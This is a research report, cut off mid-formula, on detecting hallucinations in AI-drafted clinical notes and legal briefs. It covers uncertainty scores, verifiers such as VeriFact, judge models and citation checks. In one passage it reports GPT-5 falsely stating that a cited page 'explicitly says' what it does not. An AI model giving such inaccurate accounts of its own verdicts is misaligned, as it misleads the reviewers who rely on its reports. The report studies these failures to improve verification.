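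A second model can help detect errors that the first model makes consistently. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a second model's hidden states to the detector improved it for every model tested, and larger models from another family seemed to help most. But *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* warns that errors shared by models can look like strong agreement.

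Repeated errors are a particular concern in drafting because the prompt is the same every time. If the model tends to fill an empty medication field with a common drug, "amlodipine 5 mg daily" could appear in all ten samples. A plausible inference could also appear in all ten, such as the one in Asgari and colleagues' study that a cough was "possibly exacerbated by smoking".

Uncertainty scores also can't mark an omission, because an ulcer left out of the note has no tokens to score. Comparing several sampled notes might reveal some omissions, though. If the ulcer appears in seven of ten samples but not in the note the doctor sees, a program could flag it.

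### Long drafts

A whole note makes many claims, so two samples can agree on some and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues split a text into factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. The questions keep the new answers on the same topic as the claim, whereas a regenerated sentence may be about something else. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method worked better than asking the model whether each claim was true. However, a note with 40 claims and two questions per claim would need 240 extra answers.

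In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested a different version of semantic entropy on long answers to medical questions, sampling ten continuations from the point just before each name, date, number or citation. It reached an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.65. They also trained a small classifier, applied to the model's hidden states as it writes, which reached about 0.90 when they fine-tuned the model slightly as well.

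The table compares semantic entropy with trained detectors in four settings. The studies used different models and questions, so only results in the same row can be compared fairly.

| Setting | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | Detector trained on hidden states (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers without source passages (Farquhar and colleagues) | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Short answers with source passages (Tong and colleagues) | 0.62–0.74 | 0.78–0.89 |
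| Long medical answers (Obeso and colleagues) | 0.60–0.65 | 0.90–0.91 |
| Self-consistent errors only (Tan and colleagues) | 0.36–0.54 | 0.75–0.86 |

Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 leaves the reviewer a lot of work. On long texts, the detector built by Obeso and colleagues found about 70% of hallucinated items while flagging 10% of correct ones, and they consider it too unreliable for high-stakes use. If those rates held for a clinic checking 10,000 sentences, 150 of them hallucinated, the detector would flag 105 hallucinated sentences and 985 correct ones.

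The detector also checks for invented details rather than conflicts with a source document, so it might catch a fake case name but would probably miss a misgrounded citation like *Harlow*.

### Reasoning models and commercial models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Testoni and Calixto looked for signs of uncertainty in those steps. They counted the tokens, the questions and the uses of "Wait". A regression on these counts came close to semantic entropy while using only one answer. They had to fit it separately for each model because more uses of "Wait" went with wrong answers in DeepSeek-R1-70B but with right answers in s1.1-32B. The method also needs the full reasoning text, so it won't work with a service that shows only a summary.

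The discrete version of semantic entropy needs only the text of sampled answers, so it can be used with commercial models, but it may not work well on them. Testoni and Calixto found that three OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, were accurate and well calibrated, but that semantic entropy separated their right answers from their wrong ones poorly, sometimes worse than it did for small open models.

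HaluNet and similar detectors need hidden states, which a hospital can't get from a vendor that provides only text. The hospital could instead run an open model over the finished draft and read that model's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues found that a detector trained on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC on another model's text. All five models in their study were open, and detection was harder on text from the larger ones.

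### Evidence from legal text and newer models

There are few direct tests on legal drafting. Obeso and colleagues included questions about landmark US cases. They avoided less famous cases, where a lawyer is more likely to need help, because models often refused to answer questions about them.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, reused 300 statements of what a court had decided, written by models for an earlier study by Dahl and colleagues. The original labels depended on whether two model outputs agreed. Liu and colleagues instead checked every statement against the legal database Westlaw, corrected the labels that were wrong, and found only 42 of the 300 free of hallucination. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, cite the same earlier study for the finding that models often can't reliably tell when they have made a legal error.

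There appears to be no published test of these scores on court filings, or on the leading models released in 2026.

### Comparing uncertainty with fact verification

A verifier can catch a mistake the model repeats, no matter how certain the model seems. In *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (December 2025), Su, Lin and colleagues had two open models answer questions from six sets. They checked the same answers with 13 detectors based on the model's own signals and with four verifiers that searched Wikipedia for evidence.

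On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the best detector beat the best verifier on four of the six sets. On Qwen2.5-14B's answers, each approach won three. This comparison favors the detectors because it takes the best of 13 detectors but the best of only four verifiers. Detectors that did well on Llama often did much worse on Qwen, while the verifiers were more stable.

Semantic entropy did far worse here than in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, with an AUROC between 0.31 and 0.55. At 0.31, a wrong answer usually scores as more certain than a right one. Self-consistent errors could cause this, as could differences in how the two teams implemented the method.

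Verifiers and detectors fail for different reasons. Verifiers made mistakes when the search missed the relevant passage, while detectors raised false alarms when a model worded a correct answer in different ways. When one method was wrong about an answer, a method of the other type was right 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for a method of the same type.

A method combining the model's uncertainty with a verifier had the highest AUROC in 10 of the 12 comparisons. On one set of trivia questions answered by Qwen, token-based entropy alone scored 0.70, a verifier alone 0.81, and the two together 0.86. A verifier for clinic notes would have an advantage over these verifiers because it could use the transcript of the visit as evidence instead of searching Wikipedia.

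## Checking clinical statements against the patient record

A discharge summary condenses a whole hospital stay, so a verifier has to search many notes, rather than a single transcript, for the relevant lines before it can judge whether they support the summary. In the records that Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) used in *VeriFact*, a typical patient had 25 notes of about 375 words each. Their system, also called VeriFact, splits the draft into claims, retrieves facts from the record for each claim, judges the claim against those facts and combines the verdicts.

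### One sentence through the verifier

In one example from the study, the language model Llama 3.1 70B summarized the notes of a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection. The summary includes the sentence "Due to worsening septic shock, the patient required vasopressors and was intubated." Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, and an intubated patient has a breathing tube.

VeriFact has the same model rewrite the sentence as simple claims. One of them is "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock." If the model had left out "due to worsening septic shock", the claim would have been true, and the error in the original sentence would have gone unnoticed.

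VeriFact next retrieves facts relevant to the claim. It has already split every note in the record into short facts and stored each one with its date and note type. It searches these facts by both meaning and shared words, merges the results, and uses another model to rank them by relevance. For this claim, it found lines in which nurses recorded that the patient was intubated for a procedure and that staff removed the tube shortly after he returned to intensive care.

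A judge model, which is instructed to treat the record as correct, then compares the claim with the retrieved facts. It labels the claim "supported", "not supported" (which includes partial support and contradiction) or "not addressed". Here it labeled the claim "not supported" because the record gives a different reason for the tube.

The last step combines the verdicts into a score. Of the summary's 30 claims, 27 were supported, two were not supported, and one, that the patient had been vomiting, was not addressed. The score of 90% is useful for comparing systems, but it would be the same if the three failed claims were trivial. A doctor needs the list of failed claims, preferably with the most harmful first.

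Developers have to decide what each verdict covers. *CuraView* (2026), another system for checking discharge summaries, defines its target as statements that contradict the record. Taken literally, this definition excludes a drug that appears in the summary but nowhere in the record. The instructions for a judge in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) treat certainty as part of the claim, so "has pneumonia" is contradicted if the reference only raises pneumonia as a possibility.

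To check a negative claim such as "No history of stomach ulcer", a verifier should search the record for evidence of an ulcer, under all its usual names, as well as for a sentence that denies one. *VERGE* (2026), which extracts cancer symptoms from clinical notes, runs a similar search before treating a finding as absent.

### How VeriFact compared with clinicians

Chung and colleagues randomly selected 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. For each patient, they took a clinician's account of the hospital stay from the discharge summary and had Llama write another from the notes. They split both texts once into sentences and once into claims, which gave 13,290 statements. The final version of the study appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. The dataset that Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*,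 contains 13,070 statements.

Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement, using a searchable copy of the patient's notes. They didn't see the text the statement came from or know whether a person had written it. The majority label became the reference. All three disagreed on 478 statements. Two more physicians labelled each of these, and a third helped them settle any remaining disagreement. The first round took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label.

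| Statements from | Clinicians' agreement with each other | VeriFact's agreement with the final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written text, split into claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Model-written text, split into sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Clinician-written text, split into claims | 73.3% | 64.9% |
| Clinician-written text, split into sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% |

The study's abstract compares VeriFact's 92.7% with clinicians' 88.5% and suggests that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. But VeriFact's figure is for sentences, while the clinicians' figure is for claims. The 88.5% is also an average over pairs of clinicians, not the score of the best pair. VeriFact's figures come from the best of 72 combinations of settings, which were chosen using the same labels VeriFact was scored against.

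The two columns also measure different things. Two clinicians who each make occasional mistakes will disagree whenever only one of them is wrong, whereas a majority vote removes many of those mistakes. The published agreement rates imply that the average clinician matched the final label on about 94% of the model-written claims and 92% of the sentences. VeriFact does worse than that on claims and about as well on sentences. This comparison favors the clinicians, because each one's vote helped set the final label, so the fairest reading is that VeriFact does roughly as well as one clinician on model-written text.

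Raw agreement is a weak measure of how well a verifier catches hallucinations, because when errors are rare it can be high even if the verifier misses them all. If 60 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, a verifier that passes every claim agrees with the correct labels 94% of the time. One that catches 45 of the 60 but wrongly flags 55 supported claims agrees only 93% of the time. Chung and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure designed to be stable when one label dominates, but the verifier that passes everything would still score about 0.94.

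The results are much less reassuring for the "not supported" class. When at least one of the three clinicians gave a model-written claim this label, their average agreement was only 34%. A two-to-one split counts as 33%, so most of these claims must have split the clinicians this way. Across the whole dataset, the published figures imply that all three clinicians chose "not supported" for only about 5% to 8% of the statements that any of them gave that label. Because the clinicians set the reference labels and rarely agreed on which claims were unsupported, these labels can't be used to show that a verifier finds such claims reliably.

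VeriFact recognized supported statements well but often labeled statements "not supported" when clinicians had chosen "not addressed". In model-written text split into sentences, it never used "not addressed". Merging the two negative labels raised its agreement on clinician-written claims from about 65% to 79%. A hospital that only wants to know which lines to check can merge them, but it can then no longer tell a line that conflicts with the record from one that may be new information.

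The number of retrieved facts affected agreement most. With the best search method and the facts in date order, agreement on model-written claims rose from 70.9% with five facts per claim to 88.8% with 50, and was still rising. Many apparent hallucinations therefore occurred because the search had missed relevant facts.

### Errors from splitting text into claims

A verifier like VeriFact splits both the draft and the record into individual statements. If it drops a claim from the draft, nobody checks it. If it drops a fact from the record, a true statement in the draft can look unsupported.

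Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FactEHR*, had four language models split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems into facts. They measured the result in two directions:

$$P=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}[d\models c],\qquad R=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}[C\models s]$$

Here $d$ is the note, $S$ is its set of sentences and $C$ is the set of facts that the model produced. The expression $[d\models c]$ is 1 if the note fully supports the fact $c$ and 0 otherwise. Precision, $P$, falls when the model invents or distorts facts, and recall, $R$, falls when the facts leave out part of a sentence.

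When GPT-4o split discharge summaries into facts, its precision was 97.0% and its recall was 79.0%, so most of what it wrote was right but about a fifth of the sentences lost some information. Clinicians who reviewed 20 of the splits found only one complete. Some long notes were split into more than 200 facts, and information was still missing. The models also differed in how finely they split the summaries, from 0.60 facts per sentence for Llama 3 8B to 1.55 for o1-mini. The clinicians judged all of GPT-4o's facts correct, but only 45% of Llama 3 8B's.

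These were notes written by people, full of fragments and abbreviations. Model-written drafts are easier to split, but a verifier will still have to check them against a record that contains many notes like these.

The choice of splitter can also change a score when the text and the verifier stay the same. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) took 300 answers that a model had rewritten from doctors' replies to patients, and checked the claims in them against the original replies. With one splitter, 81% of the claims passed, compared with 93% and 94% with two others. The first splitter produced 28.6 claims per answer, including fragments such as "The tests are rare" from a sentence that began "If the tests are rare". The splitter with the 94% score produced only 3.9 claims per answer, and none at all for 44 of the 300 answers. Two products' percentages of supported claims are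 therefore comparable only if the same splitter produced the claims. Discharge summaries are less conversational than patient advice, but clinical notes also contain conditions, and dropping the condition from "Restart ibuprofen if the scan is clear" would leave a dangerous instruction.

Some errors occur when the splitter applies one phrase to every item in a list. A summary in the VeriFact study listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out. From this, the splitter produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound does not examine.

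Checking whole sentences avoids these problems but creates another, because a sentence with one true and one false claim can have only one label. A reasonable compromise is to check each claim separately but also give the judge the original sentence, so that it can detect any conditions the claim leaves out. The system can also run the recall test on the draft and send the doctor any sentence that its claims don't fully cover.

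### What matching can settle

The simplest check is to look for the same value in the patient's record. It suits doses, dates and test results, where a small error can produce an equally plausible value. If the laboratory reported a potassium of 3.4 and the draft has 4.3, a reader sees a normal result, but a program that compares digits finds the mismatch. A program can also check that a discharge date follows the admission date, or that daily doses add up to the stated total. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) breaks each statement into an entity, an attribute, a value and a time, and uses logical rules to compare these fields with the record.

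Matching doesn't account for a value's context. "Amlodipine 5 mg" matches a line that says a doctor stopped the drug two years ago, or one about the patient's husband. Matching also can't verify causes or degrees of certainty, and it may flag a correct dose as an error if the record has 0.5 g and the draft has 500 mg. For answers based on clinical guidelines, *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) sensibly uses exact matching to confirm that a quotation appears in the source and a judge model to assess whether it supports the claim.

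In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) tested a matching-based score on RAGTruth, a public collection of model responses in which people have marked unsupported passages. The authors work for FlowX.AI, which sells software of this kind, and used a simplified version of its method. This version looks for exact and near matches between the response and its source and checks the arithmetic. They set its threshold on a separate set of responses and scored 2,700 new ones, none of which were clinical notes.

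| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 0.627 |
| Exact and near matches, plus arithmetic | 0.640 |
| Judge model (GPT-5.4-mini) | 0.843 |
| Judge model (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.846 |
| Average of matching and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.841 |

Matching did far worse than either judge, and averaging the two scores didn't help. At the chosen threshold, the matching score found 84% of the responses with hallucinations, but only by flagging about 71% of all responses.

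The published figures don't support Răduță and colleagues' description of matching as a strong detector for text written from structured records. Its F1 there was 0.776, and flagging every response would have given about 0.78. The figures imply that about 64% of those responses contained a hallucination and that the program flagged about 93% of them. The test also scored whole responses, most of which contain a lot of text that matching wasn't meant to judge. A hospital could test matching more fairly by planting wrong doses and dates in real drafts and counting how many the program finds.

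### Entailment models, judges and juries

An entailment model is usually a small language model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. For example, "Left pleural effusion increased from prior scan" entails that there is fluid around the left lung, although the wording differs. These models are small enough that a hospital can run them on its own computers and check every claim. But Munnangi and colleagues found that older ones such as RoBERTa consistently did worse than GPT-4o at this task. RadGraph F1, a score based on matching medical terms, also agreed poorly with experts' judgments.

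They therefore used GPT-4o as a judge and had clinicians label 1,036 of the same pairs of texts. GPT-4o recognized 96% of the pairs in which one text supported the other, but 14% of the pairs it labeled as supported were not. Wrongly labeling a pair as supported is the more dangerous mistake for a verifier, because it lets a hallucination through. For some of these pairs, the task was to judge whether a list of facts covered a whole sentence, which may be harder than checking one claim against a note.

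Individual verdicts can also be unstable. In one VeriFact example, the judge checked a claim that taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone had caused a patient's confusion. It received the same seven facts in two different orders. When the facts were sorted by relevance, it answered "not supported" because doctors had blamed an infection. It changed its answer to "supported" when they were sorted by date, because a nurse had recorded that the patient took Ambien. The order made little difference to VeriFact's average accuracy, so only repeated runs on the same claim would reveal this instability.

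The prompts used for checking also need to be reviewed for clinical errors. One worked example in VeriFact's prompt calls a hemoglobin A1c of 6.8% normal, although the usual cutoff for diagnosing diabetes is 6.5%.

A jury of several models can reduce such errors, and the voting rule determines whether it mainly reduces missed hallucinations or false flags. Suppose three judges each catch 70% of hallucinations and wrongly flag 3% of supported claims, and their mistakes are independent. If a flag requires two votes, the jury catches 78% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 0.3% of supported claims. If one vote is enough, it catches 97% but wrongly flags 9%. Real judges make some of the same mistakes, so the gains will be smaller. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* concludes that a jury can reliably reproduce physicians' judgments when checking facts in clinical summaries.

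Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used two models from different families to filter suspected errors in 565 notes from three commercial note-writing products. They told each model to refute every suspected error it defensibly could. Of the 5,898 suspected errors important enough to consider, 618 remained. This strict filter gives reviewers a short list, but it may have rejected some real errors. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard applied.

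| Checker | Best use | Main weakness | Cost for a 30-claim summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Doses, dates, results, quotations | Ignores meaning and context | Almost nothing |
| Entailment model | First pass on simple claims | Clinical shorthand, facts spread over several notes | 30 runs of a small model |
| Judge model | Causes, certainty, paraphrase | Passes some unsupported claims, unstable verdicts | 30 runs of a large model, plus splitting |
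| Jury of three | Disputed or high-harm claims | Shared blind spots | 90 runs of a large model, plus splitting |

All of these checks take much less time than a physician's review. *Artificial Authority* describes a study in which a judge model rated the overall quality of a clinical summary in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. It makes sense to run matching on every value and a judge on every claim, and to reserve the jury for medications, allergies and diagnoses. The matching result should be shown as a separate warning, because averaging it with the judge's score can hide a wrong dose.

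### Delete, rewrite or flag

When a claim fails the check, the system can delete it, rewrite and recheck it, or keep it with a warning. *Hardening The Shell*, an account by Tortus, the company behind Asgari and colleagues' study, gives the example of a patient who takes paracetamol "when needed" but whose note lists 500 mg twice daily. Deleting the sentence would remove the invented dose, but also the fact that the patient takes paracetamol. A good rewrite would keep the drug and restore "when needed".

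Deleting flagged statements can't add a falsehood, but each false alarm may cause an omission. False alarms are common. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), only 44.7% to 50.6% of the claims that a verifier flagged were true hallucinations. The rest were verifier errors, differences between sources or mismatched versions of a guideline. The claims came from answers to questions about heart disease, but a discharge summary tool with the same precision would delete about as many statements that weren't hallucinations as statements that were.

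Rewriting preserves more but can introduce new errors. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that rewrites each false fact, checks it against newly retrieved text, and repeats this up to three times. The system then rewrites the whole answer to include the corrected facts, which could alter sentences that had already passed. Retrying until a rewrite passes also favors errors that the verifier misses. If 30% of rewrites are wrong, and the verifier passes 40% of the wrong ones and 97% of the right ones, then about 15% of the accepted rewrites are wrong. Using a different verifier for the second check would help, as would changing only the failed sentence.

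Tortus tested automatic correction on more than 150,000 consultations in which its verifiers had detected hallucinations, without changing the notes doctors received. It reports removing 92.7% of 193,410 detected hallucinations and raising the share of hallucination-free notes from 34% to 86%. But the same verifiers were used to detect the hallucinations and to check the corrections, so neither figure accounts for hallucinations they can't detect. If they caught 48% of hallucinations, as GPT-5 did in Bedi and colleagues' comparison, the correction would remove about 45% of the total. Tortus also says deletion guarantees a note free of unsupported statements, which would be true only with a perfect verifier.

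In a comparison on 50 consultations, Tortus found that 86% of its own notes were free of hallucinations, against 74% for the closest competitor. That is a difference of six notes, which could easily be chance. The comparison also favored Tortus if it counted errors with the same verifiers it uses to correct its notes.

Flagging leaves the decision to the doctor, who may know that the claim is true. Flags take time to read, though, and a doctor who sees too many false alarms may start to ignore them. To limit false alarms, systems such as CARE calibrate when they flag a sentence. For a drug, dose or allergy, flagging is the safest choice, and the system can show the conflicting line from the record with a suggested correction. Automatic deletion is easier to defend for content such as an unsupported line of routine advice.

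### When the record is wrong

When the record is wrong, VeriFact can pass a false statement or flag a correct one. Such errors are not rare. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, about 7.5% of the routine radiation-oncology data used for testing disagreed with the values reviewers settled on.

Clinicians often copy text from one note into the next. An error copied into ten notes becomes ten facts in the verifier's database, and a judge may count them as ten independent confirmations. VeriFact removes exact duplicates, but slightly reworded copies remain and can crowd out the one note that corrects the mistake. Grouping near-identical facts and showing the earliest source of each group would make the repetition visible.

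Old facts cause a related problem, since a medication list from two years ago can support a claim that the patient takes a drug they have since stopped. Searching only the current admission would exclude older records, but it lowered VeriFact's best agreement on model-written claims from 88.8% to 83.9%. It is probably better to keep the whole record and give more weight to recent entries for anything that changes, such as medications, although Chung and colleagues did not test this.

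Records also have gaps. A new patient may have almost no notes, and much of what doctors learn at the bedside is never recorded. MIMIC-III lacks notes from ordinary wards and outpatient clinics, which helps explain VeriFact's lower agreement on text written by clinicians, who knew things that the database did not contain. Chung and colleagues expect agreement to drop in the same way if a doctor adds new information to a model's draft before the check. It is therefore better to check the draft before the doctor edits it, and to treat "not addressed" in the edited version as a reason to ask where the information came from.

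For a clinic note, the verifier should search both the transcript and the record and show which one supports each line. If the pharmacy's list includes amlodipine but nobody mentioned it during the visit, the doctor can ask the patient whether she still takes it.

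## Checking citations and legal claims

A legal brief has to agree with decisions that many courts have published over many years, whereas a clinic note only has to match one patient's record. A brief can also cite a real decision but describe it incorrectly.

The problem became widely known in June 2023 with *Mata v. Avianca*. Two New York lawyers relied on a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted apparent copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about such errors, records that the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the fake cases instead of correcting the record.

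In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. The barrister Lee writes in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* that "the authority must exist and it must say what you claim it says." A lawyer also needs to know that no later decision has overturned the authority. A program can split this work into four checks.

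### One brief, four checks

Suppose the supplier's brief has ten citations, and a program scores the brief by the share of citations in which the program found no errors. The case names are made up.

| Check | What the program finds | Citations without a known fault |
|---|---|---|
| Does the authority exist? | *Bray v. Colton Mills* leads to no decision | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Is the quotation accurate? | The brief quotes *Orwin v. Pask* as "email is sufficient", but the opinion has "email may be sufficient" | 8 of 10 (80%) |
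| Does the passage support the claim? | *Harlow* and one other case do not support the sentences that cite them | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Is it still good law in this court? | A higher court overruled *Tarn v. Selby* in 2021 | 5 of 10 (50%) |

A vendor that ran only the first check could truthfully call nine of the ten citations "verified", including *Harlow*, which the main argument depends on. The program should therefore show which checks each citation has passed, and mark a check it couldn't run as "unknown" instead of "passed".

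### Does the authority exist?

A US citation such as 995 F.2d 348 gives a volume, a series of law reports and a first page. The program looks these up in a case database and compares the name it finds with the name in the brief. It needs both steps because an invented citation can land on a real case. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model gave 995 F.2d 348 as the citation for *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but the case at that citation is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

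The main weakness of checking citations against a database is that the database may be incomplete. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 citations from federal appeal briefs, and CourtListener, a free database of US decisions, had no match for 2,854 of them, or about 10%. Most of these used numbers assigned by the two big commercial databases, Westlaw and Lexis. A program that treated every unmatched citation as invented would wrongly flag about five citations in an accurate brief with 50. Some models make this mistake. Of 132 correct citations missing from CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged only 25.0%, because it often looked for other evidence first.

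GPT-5 also found every invented citation in the test, but the published rates imply there were only 31. By the rule of three, its true miss rate could be almost 10%. Liu and colleagues also used law report series that don't exist in these citations. A fake that cites a real series and a plausible page number is harder to distinguish from a real case missing from the database.

A fake case can turn up in a search because a judge has written about it in a real opinion. The program must therefore confirm that it has found the cited decision itself, not just an opinion that mentions it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases have chosen to represent these fake cases.

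### Is the quotation accurate?

To check a quotation, the program searches the opinion for the quoted words. It has to allow for changes that lawyers properly make, such as square brackets around an altered letter or dots for omitted words, and for scanning errors in old opinions. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, shows a filing that cited the real case *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but attributed to it the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable." Those words are not in the opinion, so a text search would expose the error.

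The check requires the opinion's full text, and its page numbers if the brief cites a particular page. Commercial publishers produce the official page numbers, so public databases often lack them. In Liu and colleagues' study, 19.9% of the opinions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

A quotation can also pass a text search and still be misleading. The words may come from a dissenting judge, or from the court's summary of an argument it rejected.

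Language models are a poor substitute for an exact text search when checking quotations. Liu and colleagues created misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, which an exact comparison would catch whenever the source text was available. GPT-5, working as an agent that could run searches and read opinions in several steps, found 95.2% of these errors. The much smaller Qwen3-8B found 31.0%.

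### Does the passage support the claim?

A program has to find the relevant passage, and then a judge model has to decide whether the passage supports the sentence in the brief, because no lookup can answer that question.

Verma tested the second step with 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Verma gave the models a paragraph from a court opinion or a brief, with one citation marked, and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page. Verma left some citations alone and changed others. When the new citation led to an unrelated case, the models detected the change at least 93% of the time. When it led to another case that the same court opinion had cited nearby, they detected it 74% to 93% of the time. They did much worse when only the page number was wrong.

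| Model | Wrong pages found, opinions | Sound citations flagged, opinions | Wrong pages found, briefs | Sound citations flagged, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, stricter instructions | 67.7% | 13.7% | 89.2% | 19.0% |

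The stricter instructions told the model to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation merely because the topic matched. With them, every model found more wrong pages but also flagged more sound citations. Suppose a brief has 50 citations, two of them unsupported. At its rates for briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro would on average find 1.7 of the two and wrongly flag 5.7 of the other 48. The stricter instructions would raise these figures to 1.8 and 9.1, or about 26 extra false alarms for each extra error found.

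Models' explanations for their verdicts can mislead a reviewer. In one of Verma's examples, a sentence about the rule that courts must read statements in context cited a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and falsely wrote that the page "explicitly says" something about context. GPT-5 gave an explanation like this for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted. A lawyer who reads only the explanation would probably believe it, so a checker should show the passage itself.

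Searching the page for the quoted words would have prevented many of these mistakes. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a citation with a quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time. Running this search first and giving the result to the judge model would add almost no computation.

Citing the wrong page only roughly approximates the error in *Harlow*, where the brief cites the right page but misdescribes the decision. Some of Verma's altered citations may also have been acceptable, since three legal analysts agreed with the intended labels only 84% to 88% of the time on a small sample. Verma's early experiments with closely related cases, such as one that criticizes another, suggest that errors involving such cases may be even harder to detect.

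Liu and colleagues tested misdescribed cases more directly, and their systems had to find the opinions themselves. They altered statements of what a court had decided and added the statements from Dahl and colleagues' study. The GPT-5 agent found 83.2% of the false statements. But 258 of the 416 false statements in the whole dataset came from the earlier study, where most statements were false, so a checker that labels nearly everything false would do well on that part.

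| System | Errors found, all types | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without searches | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

About six in ten of the GPT-5 agent's flags were wrong, even though roughly a quarter of the citations in the dataset contained an error. In a careful lawyer's brief, which would have fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. A firm might prefer GPT-5 for a final check before filing, when a missed error has serious consequences, and Claude Code for routine use.

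The test used short excerpts, with a median of two citations each, but the GPT-5 agent still reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of them. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations, so checking a whole brief would take much more computing and give the agent more chances to lose track. The agent did find more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made themselves in briefs filed before 2022, such as a misspelled party and a wrong volume number.

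### Is it still good law in this court?

Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, a commercial service that records how later decisions have treated the case. Demir and Canbaz describe the colored flags that warn of negative treatment. A program can read the flag and then compare the court that decided the case with the court that will read the brief, since a decision from another state may be good law there but not binding on this court.

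The main obstacle is that CourtListener's data don't record whether a case is still good law. This affects any tool that searches decisions directly. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that appeal courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, and calls detecting overturned cases automatically an unresolved research problem. A model could read each new decision and record which cases it overrules, which is the task that *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) sets. But models can't yet replace a citator if they miss as many invalidated cases as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in Demir and Canbaz's test.

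A plain lookup is a good option where a reliable record exists. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judge models can tell if a cited clause is in force, and compares them with a method that uses no language model. That method flags a clause only if an official register marks it as fully or partly superseded, so any mistake is a mistake in the register, which somebody can find and correct.

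A citator flags a whole case, even if a brief relies on only one of its rules. If a later court rejected one of the three points that a case decided, the flag may be a false alarm for the other two. Treating an overruled rule as good law is more dangerous. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) repeats an example from Magesh and colleagues, in which a LexisNexis tool presented the rule in *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the decision that overruled it. A lawyer would have had to read that decision to find the error.

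### Why a list of cases can't give a rate

Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). To be included, a decision must normally find or imply that a party relied on hallucinated material. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 entries on October 12. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

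*AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* analyzed 342 US entries up to October 2025 and found that 91% included invented cases or citations. More than half of those entries also contained other errors, such as false quotations. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which covers incidents up to mid-December 2025, found that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

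These figures describe the errors that courts have written about. The number of entries is roughly

$$\text{entries} = N\,p\,d\,r$$

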